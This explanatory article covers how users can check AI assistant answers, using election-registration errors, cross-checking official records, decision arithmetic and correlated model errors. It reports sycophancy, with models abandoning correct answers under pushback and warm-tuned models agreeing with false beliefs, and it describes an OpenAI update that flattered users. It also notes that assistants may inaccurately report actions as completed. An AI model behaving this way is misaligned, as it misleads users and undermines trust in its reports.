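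NPR reported the results in November 2026, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, with replies from two developers. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which lets programs send questions to a model without using the consumer app. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on Claude's web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. If so, the figure of one in four may already be too high for Copilot, though the improvement doesn't change the answers voters received in October.

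de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, found a similar overall rate in June. They asked six models 15 questions about each of ten states and compared the replies with official sources. Of the English answers, 12% were outdated or inaccurate. Another 16% were right on the main point but unclear or incomplete in a way that could trip up a voter. They too used developer interfaces for five of the six models, and they chose states with recent or disputed rule changes, where errors are more likely.

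States United, by contrast, found no factual errors in 402 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI in January and February 2026. A few months earlier, it had found errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9% of Google's. Better systems may explain some of the improvement, but the second round also covered only three states, down from six. Its questions were common ones, such as when the primary was. De la Fuente and colleagues also asked about complications, such as what happens when an election office can't verify a voter's signature.

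Published error rates run from 0% to 14%, and a voter can't tell which rate best fits her own question. De la Fuente and colleagues found that even the same model sometimes gave correct information about an issue in one answer and incorrect information about it in another.

### Checking one answer, step by step

Suppose that on 21 October 2026, a woman in Michigan who has never registered to vote asks an assistant whether she can still register for the coming election. It answers: "You missed the October 19 deadline to register online or by mail, so you can't vote on November 3. Your city clerk, whose office is open until 5 p.m., can register you for the next election if you bring photo ID." She can check the answer as follows.

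1. Split the answer into single claims, each of which could be true or false by itself. This one contains five: the date of the election, the deadline for online and mail registration, the claim that she is too late to vote, the need for photo ID and the clerk's opening hours.

2. Pick the claims that the decision depends on. She is deciding whether to visit the clerk before the election, so the claim that she is too late matters most. If it is wrong, she will also need to know what to bring and when the office is open.

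3. Identify who keeps the record. For registration rules it is the state, and for opening hours it is the clerk. For rent it would be the signed lease, and for a drug dose the prescription label.

4. Open the record independently, by typing the office's address or searching for the office by name. A link in the answer may lead to another state's page or to last year's. Using the assistant's link is fine if the user looks at the address and confirms that it belongs to the right office. In the United States, addresses ending in ".gov" are reserved for government bodies.

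5. Find the passage that covers the claim, and read the text around it. Searching the page for a word such as "deadline" is quicker than searching for the assistant's sentence, which may not match the official wording.

6. Compare names, dates, amounts and conditions one at a time. Then mark each claim supported, contradicted or not found.

The table shows the result of comparing the answer with Michigan's page *Register to vote*.

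| Claim in the answer | On the state's page | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The election is on 3 November | The page counts days before the election and gives no calendar date | Not found |
| The deadline for online and mail registration was 19 October | 15 days before Election Day | Supported, if the election is on 3 November |
| She is too late to vote in this election | She can register in person at the clerk's office if she is in line by 8 p.m. on Election Day | Contradicted |
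| She must bring photo ID | The clerk will ask for it, but a voter without it can sign an affidavit | Contradicted |
| The clerk's office is open until 5 p.m. | The page links to a directory of clerks | Not found |

The most important error is easy to miss because it follows a correct date. Someone who searched for "Michigan registration deadline October 19" would find the date confirmed and might stop there. The error begins at the word "so", where the assistant applies the deadline to every method of registration, although the deadline covers only some of them.

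A claim that the voter can't find in the record may still be true. The voter can call the clerk about the opening hours. For the election date, a voting guide from Rutgers University in New Jersey lists 3 November 2026 as Election Day and 19 October as Michigan's deadline for registering online or by mail. The two dates are 15 days apart, which fits Michigan's rule.

Even a fact as basic as the date of the election is worth checking. Meta's model Muse Spark twice gave de la Fuente and colleagues 4 November as Election Day, instead of 3 November. Online registration in Michigan closes 15 days before the election, so a voter who counted back from the wrong date would have arrived at 20 October, a day after the deadline.

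### What the check can miss

The assistant in this example also left out a requirement. People who register in Michigan within 14 days of an election must bring proof of residency, such as a utility bill or lease with their current name and address. This applies to the voter because on 21 October the election is 13 days away. The answer doesn't mention the requirement, so she has no claim to mark as contradicted and will learn of it only if she reads the rest of the passage.

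Omissions like this were more common than errors in de la Fuente and colleagues' test, and they were more likely when the question raised the issue less directly. Utah asks mail voters to write four digits from an identity document on their ballots, but a ballot without them can still be counted if the signature matches. Of the 12 answers to a question about this rule, 10 mentioned the signature. Voters asking three other questions about voting by mail might have needed the same information, but only 9 of the 36 answers to those questions mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those 9 explained what happens if they are missing.

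To catch omissions, de la Fuente and colleagues wrote out a complete answer to each question from official sources before grading any of the models' answers. A user can do a shorter version of this by reading the official rule, writing down what she has to do and by when, and only then going back to the assistant's answer. If she starts from the answer, she will tend to check only the things it mentions.

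Official pages can also be out of date. De la Fuente and colleagues advise election offices to look for old pages and documents from past elections that are still online. In Arizona, for example, when an election office can't match the signature on a mail ballot, the voter has a few days to confirm that it is hers. Under an older version of the law, she had five business days after an election that included a federal office. A temporary law changed this to five calendar days for elections from 2024 to 2026, which moved the 2026 deadline from 10 November to 8 November. Every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the older deadline, and a user who checked it against the older version of the law would have marked that answer as supported.

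A date on the page helps with this. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *NVRA instructions Michigan English* (2025), which gives instructions for the national mail registration form, shows that the commission last updated Michigan's entry on 17 September 2024. That is two years before the voter's question, so the date alone would leave some doubt, but the page gives the same deadlines as the state's own page.

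Both pages describe rules set by the state, so they are not independent, and comparing them mainly helps the voter catch an outdated page or a passage she has misread. If the pages disagreed, she could call the clerk, who will decide whether to accept her application.

### Lateral reading

A user who doesn't know who keeps the record, or whose search leads to a site she has never heard of, can try lateral reading, which means leaving the page to look for information about it on other websites. Suppose the voter finds a page called "Michigan Voter Help" with an official-looking seal. She can't rely on its design or its "About" page, because the people who made the site control both. Instead, she would open a new tab, search for the organisation's name, and look for who runs it and whether the state links to it.

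Professional fact-checkers work this way. *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* (Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues, 2022) describes a second technique they use, click restraint, which means looking beyond the first results a search engine suggests. A voter using it would read down the list until she reached the state's own site, even if several commercial sites appeared above it.

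Teachers can train people to judge online sources. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2021), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues tested six one-hour lessons that high-school teachers gave over three months in a required government course. Students who took the lessons improved more at this skill than similar students who did not.

*Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* describes a civics course in which 136 students learned lateral reading and 94 did not. Before and after the course, the students rated how often they used four checking strategies, from 1 (never) to 5 (constantly).

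| | Taught: before | Taught: after | Not taught: before | Not taught: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find out who publishes the website | 3.01 | 3.53 | 2.76 | 2.97 |
| Find out more about the author | 3.01 | 3.26 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Look for the original source | 3.62 | 3.57 | 3.57 | 3.53 |
| Check with another source | 3.82 | 3.81 | 3.70 | 3.62 |
| Average of the four | 3.36 | 3.54 | 3.22 | 3.28 |

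Students who had the lessons reported a larger increase in how often they investigated publishers than the other group did. They did not report comparing sources more often, perhaps because they already said they did so a lot. These ratings are weak evidence, since people's accounts of their own checking can be unreliable, as they were in Yazan and colleagues' experiment.

Trials of lateral reading generally find that it helps, but by widely varying amounts, and the effect of a single short lesson may fade within weeks. In most of the trials, people judged websites or news stories, not AI answers. Lateral reading also addresses only one of the previous section's four questions about a citation: whether the source is in a position to know. A user who starts at the state's election site has largely settled that question already and can spend her time reading the rule.

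Assistants could make it easier for users to start with official sources. States United found that ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in only 39.4% of its responses in early 2026. The rate was 88.2% when people asked for their nearest polling place, apparently because the model did not know their address and had to refer them to the state's search tool. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced in a 20 October update that ChatGPT now used voting information from Democracy Works, which compiles it with state and local officials. ChatGPT's responses also link to official sources so that people can check the details. These changes may have made ChatGPT more accurate than the earlier tests suggest.

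### Checking what an assistant has done

Some assistants can send emails and make payments for the user, then report that they have finished. That report is also generated text and may be wrong. For example, the email may still be a draft, or the payment may have failed.

Suppose the Michigan voter had started on 12 October, when she could still register by emailing a scanned application to her clerk. She gives an assistant access to her email account, and it tells her: "I've sent your signed application to the city clerk." The record of this is the sent folder. She should open it herself, because the assistant's summary of the folder would be one more answer to check. Then she can make the same comparisons as before:

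- The message is in the sent folder and not among the drafts.
- The address matches the one for her clerk in the state's directory.
- The attachment opens, and it is the signed form.
- The date is 19 October or earlier.

The sent folder shows that the email left her account, but not that the clerk received it or accepted the form. The inbox may contain a notice that the message could not be delivered. To find out whether she is registered, she can check a separate record on the state's voter website.

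If an assistant tells a user that it has paid her $60 parking ticket, she can check her bank statement to see whether $60 went to the town. A payment still marked "pending" may not go through. The statement usually won't show which ticket the money paid for, so she also needs the town's receipt with the ticket number. If no payment appears, she should find out why before telling the assistant to try again, or she may pay twice.

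### When is a check worth the trouble?

A user can't check everything, but a simple calculation can help her decide when to check. Let p be the chance that the answer contains an error that would hurt her, L the loss if she acts on it, d the chance that a check catches the error in time, and c the time, effort and money a check takes.

If she doesn't check, her expected loss is p × L. If she does, she pays c and still suffers the loss when the check misses the error, so her expected cost is c + p × L × (1 − d). Checking is cheaper when

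p × L × d > c

Suppose the voter would rather lose $200 than miss the election. She takes p = 0.14 from the test of seven chatbots, expects the state's page to expose an error 95% of the time, and values the five minutes it takes at $2. Then

0.14 × $200 × 0.95 = $26.60

This is far more than $2, so she should check.

The 14% figure is probably too high for this purpose, because it includes errors that would not have harmed a voter. Only 5.9% of the answers in that test could have misled someone into missing a deadline or a required step. With p = 0.059, the expected benefit falls to $11.21, still well above $2. With $200 at stake, checking is worthwhile as long as p is above about 1.1%, so she doesn't need to settle whether the true error rate is 6% or 14%.

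Suppose she asks which year a film came out, to settle a friendly argument. She puts the chance of an error at 5% and the embarrassment of being wrong at $1. Looking it up would take about a minute, which she values at 50 cents. Even if the check always worked, its expected benefit would be 0.05 × $1 × 1 = 5 cents, less than the value of her time. She may as well believe the answer unless she enjoys looking it up.

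Stakes and error rates are the obvious parts of this formula, but d deserves as much attention. If she checks the registration deadline after it has passed, d is zero, because she can no longer do anything about it. A poor source also lowers d, and it can do harm by persuading her to reject a correct answer. Let f be the chance that a check does this when the answer is right, and suppose that rejecting a right answer costs as much as accepting a wrong one. Checking then pays only when

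p × L × d > c + (1 − p) × f × L

With an official page, f should be close to zero. But suppose she pastes the assistant's sentence into a search engine and believes the first site she finds, so that d is 0.3 and f is 0.1. The benefit of checking is then 0.14 × $200 × 0.3 = $8.40 and the cost is $2 + 0.86 × 0.1 × $200 = $19.20, so she would do better not to check. These values of d and f are invented, but searching raised belief in false news in experiments by Aslett and colleagues, which suggests that a bad search can be worse than none.

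To use the formula, she must also be able to estimate the size of the loss. When the answer is about a drug dose or a symptom, the possible loss is so large that almost any quick, reliable check is worthwhile, and she gains little by calculating a figure.

### What a clean record of checks shows

p is the hardest number to know. Published tests give a rough idea, but a user could also keep a tally of the answers she has checked and how many were wrong, which is the track record Goldman recommends. Checking answers against a record keeps her from counting only the errors she happened to notice.

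If a user checks 30 answers and finds no errors, the assistant may still be wrong 5% or even 10% of the time. With a 10% error rate, the chance of 30 right answers in a row is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. With a 5% error rate, it is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

Statisticians have a shortcut for this called the rule of three. After n checks with no errors, the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the tally is about 3/n. "Reasonably compatible" means that the chance of seeing no errors would be at least 5%. The limit is the rate r for which

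(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

For small r, the left side is close to e^(−rn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so rn is about 3. With 30 checks, the rule gives 3/30 = 10%, and the exact answer is 9.5%. To lower the limit to 1%, she would need about 300 checks without an error.

A single error raises the limit considerably. One error in 30 checks is an observed rate of 3.3%, but the data are still compatible with a true rate as high as about 15%. The limit also rises if the checks miss errors. When n checks find no errors but can detect only a fraction d of them, the limit becomes 3/(n × d), so 30 clean checks that catch half of the errors are compatible with an error rate of up to about 20%.

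Still, 30 clean checks would give her good reason to think that the assistant's error rate on the kinds of question she asks is below 14%, because at that rate the chance of such a run would be only about 1%. She could then relax about minor questions but keep checking the important ones, since even a small p justifies a quick check when the stakes are high.

All of this assumes that the 30 answers are a fair sample of the answers she will get next. If she checks only the answers that surprise her, her tally applies only to surprising answers. Asking the same question ten times doesn't count as ten checks, because the model may give the same right or wrong answer each time.

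An error rate measured on one topic also may not hold for another. By the rule of three, States United's 402 responses without an error would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 0.7%. The real limit is higher, because the researchers asked the same questions repeatedly, and at least 79 of the responses only listed links, with no explanation that could be wrong. But even a limit of 1% or 2% would apply only to the common questions they asked about three states. In de la Fuente and colleagues' test, the share of outdated or inaccurate answers ranged from 7% for Georgia to 28% for Ohio.

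The language also matters. In the same test, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, but only 55% of the Spanish ones were. A bilingual user who has checked an assistant in English should start a new tally before relying on it in Spanish.

She should also start a new tally when the developer replaces the model, which can happen without any change to the app's name. Models can differ widely. In June, 89% of GPT-5.5's English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 64% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. A new version may well be better, but she can't tell that from the old tally. The product around a model can also change suddenly. Around 2 February 2026, in the middle of States United's study, Google's AI began replacing its written summaries of election information with lists of links. A user who had checked the summaries could not have judged from those checks how reliable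 the links were.

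## Can a second question or a second AI replace the record?

Looking up a record takes a few minutes, and the user may not know who keeps it. The user can more quickly ask the assistant whether it is sure, rephrase the question, or try a different assistant. Each method produces a second answer to compare with the first. A match is stronger evidence when the two answers are less likely to be wrong together.

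### "Are you sure?"

When a user types "Are you sure?", the program sends the model the conversation so far, and the model generates another reply. Unless the assistant also runs a search, the model has no new information about the question.

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. They replied to each first answer with "Are you sure?" and, separately, with "You are wrong!"

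| Number of answers | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 133 | 131 | 169 | 73 |
| "Are you sure?": right answers lost | 72 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| "Are you sure?": wrong answers corrected | 6 | 10 | 7 | 12 |
| "You are wrong!": right answers lost | 30 | 93 | 14 | 14 |
| "You are wrong!": wrong answers corrected | 11 | 11 | 11 | 18 |

Asking GPT-5.2 "Are you sure?" and always taking its second answer would have cut accuracy from 66.5% to 33.5%. Doing the same with Gemini 3 Pro would have raised accuracy slightly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was fairly stable when asked if it was sure but gave up most of its right answers when told it was wrong. Experience with one assistant, or one way of challenging it, is therefore a poor guide to others.

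In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), newer models answered yes-or-no questions and then faced disagreement from an expert. About 90% of their first answers were right.

| | Right answers reversed | Wrong answers reversed | Share of reversals where the first answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 12.6% | 22.2% | 18% |
| Grok 4.5 | 7.1% | 16.0% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.4% | 13.0% | 25% |
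| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.4% | 14.8% | 57% |

All four models reversed wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, so a reversal is some evidence that the first answer was wrong. But the models had given many more right answers than wrong ones, so for three of them, most reversals changed a right answer to a wrong one. The figures in the last column are rough because each model gave only about 25 wrong answers at first.

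Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the arithmetic behind this. If a is the share of first answers that are right, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × share of wrong answers corrected − a × share of right answers lost

When 90% of a model's first answers are right, asking it to reconsider raises accuracy only if it corrects wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it changes right ones to wrong. Zhang asked 29 open models to reconsider their answers without new information. On yes-or-no reading questions, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed 5.4% of its right ones to wrong. Its accuracy still fell by about a percentage point, because 89% of its first answers had been right.

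By Zhang's counts, 11% of Llama's answers were wrong before the second look. Of the answers it then changed, 43% had been wrong, compared with 8% of those it kept. A change was therefore a good reason to look the answer up, although the new answer was more likely to be wrong than the old one. An unchanged answer was only slightly more likely to be right than before.

The content of the reply can help too. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, challenged models on arithmetic problems with known answers. Under most of the polite challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out a calculation in 70% to 91% of its replies, up from 15% without a challenge, and about nine in ten of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing a calculation. When a user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion, it gave up right answers more often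 than wrong ones. A user who questions a deadline has something to check if the reply counts out the days, but not if it only apologizes and gives a new date.

She should also leave her own guess out when she challenges an answer. In *Not One Belief* (2026), asking again corrected almost no wrong answers. Supplying the right answer corrected many, but supplying a plausible wrong one made many right answers wrong. If she writes "Isn't it 21 days?" and the assistant agrees, it may only be repeating her guess.

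### Asking again in other words

A rephrased question works better in a new chat, because an earlier answer can influence the next one. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested this with one open model, Qwen3.5-27B. A short note naming the right option corrected 80% of the model's errors when its wrong answer and reasoning were absent from the conversation, but only 23% when they were present.

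Even in a new chat, asking again exposes only some errors. A model that assigns similar probabilities to 21 and 28 days may answer 21 today and 28 tomorrow, and a user who sees both answers knows that at least one is wrong. But if the model's training text strongly favours the wrong number, the model may give that number every time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error. Its 544 questions, in groups of four similar versions, are easy for people. One example is counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The researchers ran each question six times on 18 models, without search or other tools, and estimated how often a model would get all four versions right on four tries each, 16 answers in all.

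The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and averaged 86% on the stricter test. If their errors had been random, the chance of 16 right answers in a row would have been only about 60% (0.97¹⁶), so the errors must have been concentrated in particular questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. A user who repeated one of those questions would have kept getting wrong answers that seemed consistent.

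These figures don't measure how often assistants fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had failed. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. Individual human testers made mistakes too, getting 91% of the original questions right, but they were not asked to answer each question 16 times.

When one of the 12 best models had any failures in a group of four similar versions of a question, it usually failed on just one and got the other three right every time. Rewording a question may therefore expose an error that repeating it would not. But Kelly and colleagues also changed details, sometimes including the correct answer, so they did not test rewording alone.

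Getting the same answer many times may add little evidence that it is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed experiments in which models answered each question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. Its most common answer was right in 52% of those cases, 48% of all cases and, by subtraction, about 35% of the cases with lower agreement. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were very hard for it, but disagreement lowered the chance of a right answer much more than agreement raised it.

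### Asking a different AI

A second assistant often makes the same mistakes as the first. In de la Fuente and colleagues' test of election answers, five of six models gave the same outdated deadline for confirming a signature in Arizona, so a voter who went with the majority answer would have believed the wrong date.

Suppose two assistants are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of questions. Now suppose that 3 questions in every 100 concern a rule that has changed, and the old version is still all over the web. Both assistants trained on it or retrieve it, so both get these questions wrong. To reach 10% overall, each must be wrong on about 7.2% of the other 97 questions. Even if those errors are independent, both assistants are now wrong on

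3% + 97% × 0.072² ≈ 3.5%

of all questions, three and a half times as often.

Researchers measure this overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when errors are independent and, for two equally accurate models, 1 when they err on exactly the same questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the formula

chance both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

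where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. With both at 10%, this is 1% + 9% × ρ. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and looked at the false ones. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.25, which would make both assistants wrong 3.25% of the time.

They also estimated each model's judgments from its internal activity. By one such method, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Yet pairs from different families accepted almost as many of the same false claims (8.9%, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family), and by another method they accepted slightly more. The models' own error rates also mattered. A user is therefore probably better off choosing a second assistant because it is accurate than because another company made it.

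The overlap can be much larger. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no direct relationship between the two models. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors. In Kelly and colleagues' test, 15 of 18 models failed the same version of a spatial puzzle, while there were hardly any failures on the other three versions.

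Asking many assistants doesn't solve this. In a multiple-choice test described in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but that is little help if the user can't tell which model was right.

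The user should also collect both answers before showing either assistant the other's. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) replied to models' correct answers with a plausible argument for a wrong option. Seven models gave up between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers, and GPT-5.1 gave up 23.4%. If one assistant changes its answer to match the other's after reading its argument, their agreement, like that of Goldman's disciple, adds little evidence.

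### Trying to catch the assistant out

Some people test an assistant as a whole instead of checking a particular answer. In Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues' *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness* (2026), 254 people in the United States looked for problematic, questionable or unfair responses from a chatbot. They held 551 conversations with it, mostly on topics from their everyday use, and often did not find the problems they expected.

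In the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy after probing it, whether or not they had found a problem. Many treated their trick questions as a personal audit and took a lack of errors to mean that the chatbot was reliable. Participants who trusted it more at the start were less likely to report problems.

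Some increase in trust may have been reasonable, since a person who expected a terrible chatbot and found a decent one has learned something. But participants held only about two conversations each. If each conversation counts as one test, two without a problem are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%, by the same calculation as the rule of three. Participants also tended to look for obvious problems, such as political favouritism, and a chatbot that avoids those may still have subtler biases. Passing a trick question is also weak evidence that a chatbot will get the next question right, as the similar versions in Kelly and colleagues' test showed.

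### Using disagreement to decide what to look up

A second assistant is most useful for deciding which answers to look up first. The table shows what would happen on 1,000 yes-or-no questions if two assistants were each wrong 10% of the time.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 833 |
| They disagree | 180 | 134 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 33 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 1.2% | 3.8% |

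With the measured correlation, a user who looks up only the 134 disagreements will find 67 of the first assistant's 100 errors if the records are clear. That is an efficient use of 134 checks, but she will miss the other 33 errors. Yazan and colleagues' participants also got no clear benefit from other AI sources when the chatbot was wrong.

When two assistants disagree on a yes-or-no question, one must be right, but in this example each has a 50% chance. The user could ask a third, but it may have learned from the same outdated page. Her parking deadline depends on the town's current rule, and if the town changed it last month, models trained before then can all agree on the old one. An assistant that searches for the new rule is useful if it finds it in the record, which the user can then open herself.

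Agreement between two assistants may be enough when little is at stake, as with the year a film came out. For the Michigan voter, the 3.8% chance of error is still well above the 1.1% at which a check becomes worthwhile, so she should open the state's page even if both assistants agree. Someone asking about knee pain has no such page, but a disagreement between assistants is a reason for her to ask a doctor.

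## Can an assistant be warm without agreeing more?

An assistant can also agree with the user herself. Suppose the user with the parking ticket writes that she has had an awful week and that the ticket must be void because the officer misspelled her street. Under her town's rules, a spelling mistake does not void a ticket. Her message contains a feeling and a claim, and an assistant can respond to each separately.

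| | Corrects the claim | Endorses the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the feeling | "That sounds like a rotten week. The spelling mistake doesn't void the ticket, though, so watch the deadline." | "That sounds like a rotten week. And you're right, the ticket is void." |
| Ignores the feeling | "The spelling mistake doesn't void the ticket. Watch the deadline." | "Correct. The ticket is void." |

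The replies in the right-hand column are sycophantic, and one of them isn't warm. The reply at the top left is warm and accurate, so a reply can be both. But people often tell white lies or soften bad news to be kind, and models learn from text that people wrote, so a model trained to sound kinder might also learn to agree more.

In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, warm wording made people more likely to agree with a wrong answer, even though its content stayed the same. The studies below test whether making a model warmer also changes the content of its answers.

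### Two updates to ChatGPT

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI traces the problem to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the developer has a model write responses, scores them using reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs-up shows only that the user liked the answer. For example, a user who is wrongly told that she doesn't have to pay a parking ticket may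 well give the answer a thumbs-up before she discovers the error.

The checks before release had a similar weakness. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model anyway, which it later called "the wrong call".

In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that qualities such as being supportive "can have unintended side effects". But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the episode doesn't establish that warmth caused the agreement. It is better evidence that users' approval is a poor test for sycophancy.

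In August 2025, users made the opposite complaint to OpenAI, that its new model GPT-5 was too cold. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the company made the model less formal and more likely to use phrases such as "good question" and "great start". Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* quotes OpenAI's statement that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy compared to the previous GPT-5 personality".

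If so, the developer added warmth without adding agreement. But Futurism points out that the company did not explain how praising users' messages differs from sycophancy. "Good question" is unwarranted praise when the question is ordinary, so the result depends on whether the tests counted such praise. A test that measured only agreement with false claims could find no change even if praise increased.

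OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later reported other tests of ChatGPT's default model from 15 August. The model's responses met OpenAI's standard 50.7% of the time in a test about emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and 27.3% of the time in a test involving signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. An October version scored 97.6% and 92.6%. OpenAI built these tests from cases that its models handled badly, so they don't represent everyday conversations. They also didn't measure sycophancy or include the model from before the change in tone, so they can't confirm or refute the August statement.

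### Training models to be warmer

A controlled experiment can change a model's warmth while holding more of its training constant. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, meaning they trained finished models further on a small set of examples. The models were Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT.

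The examples came from 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had donated to a public collection. GPT-4o rewrote the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, under instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. It was also told to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", using informal language, reassuring the user and validating their feelings. This is a strong form of warmth, and the training applied it to every reply, including technical ones.

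The researchers then gave the original and warm models four tests, covering trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the test. The warm models made more errors on all four, and the increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. After allowing for differences between models and tests, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated the average increase at 7.43 points, or about seven extra wrong answers per 100 questions.

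They also added sentences to the questions. In some, the user stated a false belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that she thought it was London. In others, she mentioned a feeling, her relationship with the assistant or the importance of the answer.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
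| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Any of three emotions | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sycophancy accounts for only part of the 11-point gap for false beliefs. Warm models made about seven more errors per 100 questions even when the user stated no belief, so the false belief added about four. A warm model can therefore give a wrong answer that the user never suggested.

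Sadness had the largest effect of any single emotion. Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly, so the warm models did not get worse every time a user mentioned her feelings. The effect of sadness is worrying for people who ask about a symptom or a debt while they are upset, though nobody knows how often real users express sadness when asking a factual question.

The article's abstract gives a larger increase in errors, 10 to 30 percentage points, but the main text does not explain how the researchers calculated that range. It probably describes individual models under the harder conditions. The average increases for sadness and false beliefs were 11 to 12 points, near the bottom of the range, and some models must have done worse than average. The range can't describe average effects on plain questions, because those were below 10 points in all four tests. For a plain question,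 7 points is the better summary.

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so the researchers looked for other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on a mathematics test and a broad multiple-choice knowledge test. The one exception was the smallest Llama model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warm replies were also shorter, and shorter replies contained more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

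For the most informative check, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations, but with direct, concise and unemotional replies. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, so fine-tuning on these conversations did not always make models much less accurate. The researchers also gave the three original models written instructions to be warm, with no further training. This affected accuracy in a similar way to warm fine-tuning, but the effects were smaller and less consistent.

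### Was it the warmth or the training?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that much of the damage comes from the training data. The donated conversations run over several turns, whereas most of the tests use single factual questions. This mismatch, which researchers call distribution shift, may make a model trained on the conversations worse at the tests, whatever the conversations' tone.

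To measure it, they added a control with no change of tone. They trained three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, on different versions of 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. One version kept the original replies, and another had warm replies written with Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions. The table gives simple averages over the three models.

| | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
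|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions: right answers | 76.3% | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| Trivia: right answers | 56.3% | 49.3% | 49.7% |
| Medical exam: right answers | 64.3% | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Empathy, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.16 | 4.26 |
| Chose the user's stated opinion | 95.2% | 96.5% | 96.3% |

Accuracy on the first three tests fell by an average of 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 points with the warm ones. The warm models were clearly more empathetic than the models trained without added warmth, and about as accurate.

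The cold control and the no-tone control isolate different things. Suppose that training on the conversations adds d errors per 100 questions whatever the tone, that warm replies add w more, and that cold replies add c, which can be negative. The differences from the original model are then

warm: d + w

cold: d + c

no added tone: d

Ibrahim and colleagues measured the first two and found that d + w was about 7 and d + c was mostly around zero or below. If coldness has no effect of its own, d is also around zero, and warmth accounts for nearly all the extra errors. But the same result could arise if the training damaged a model and a direct, concise style offset the damage. They acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

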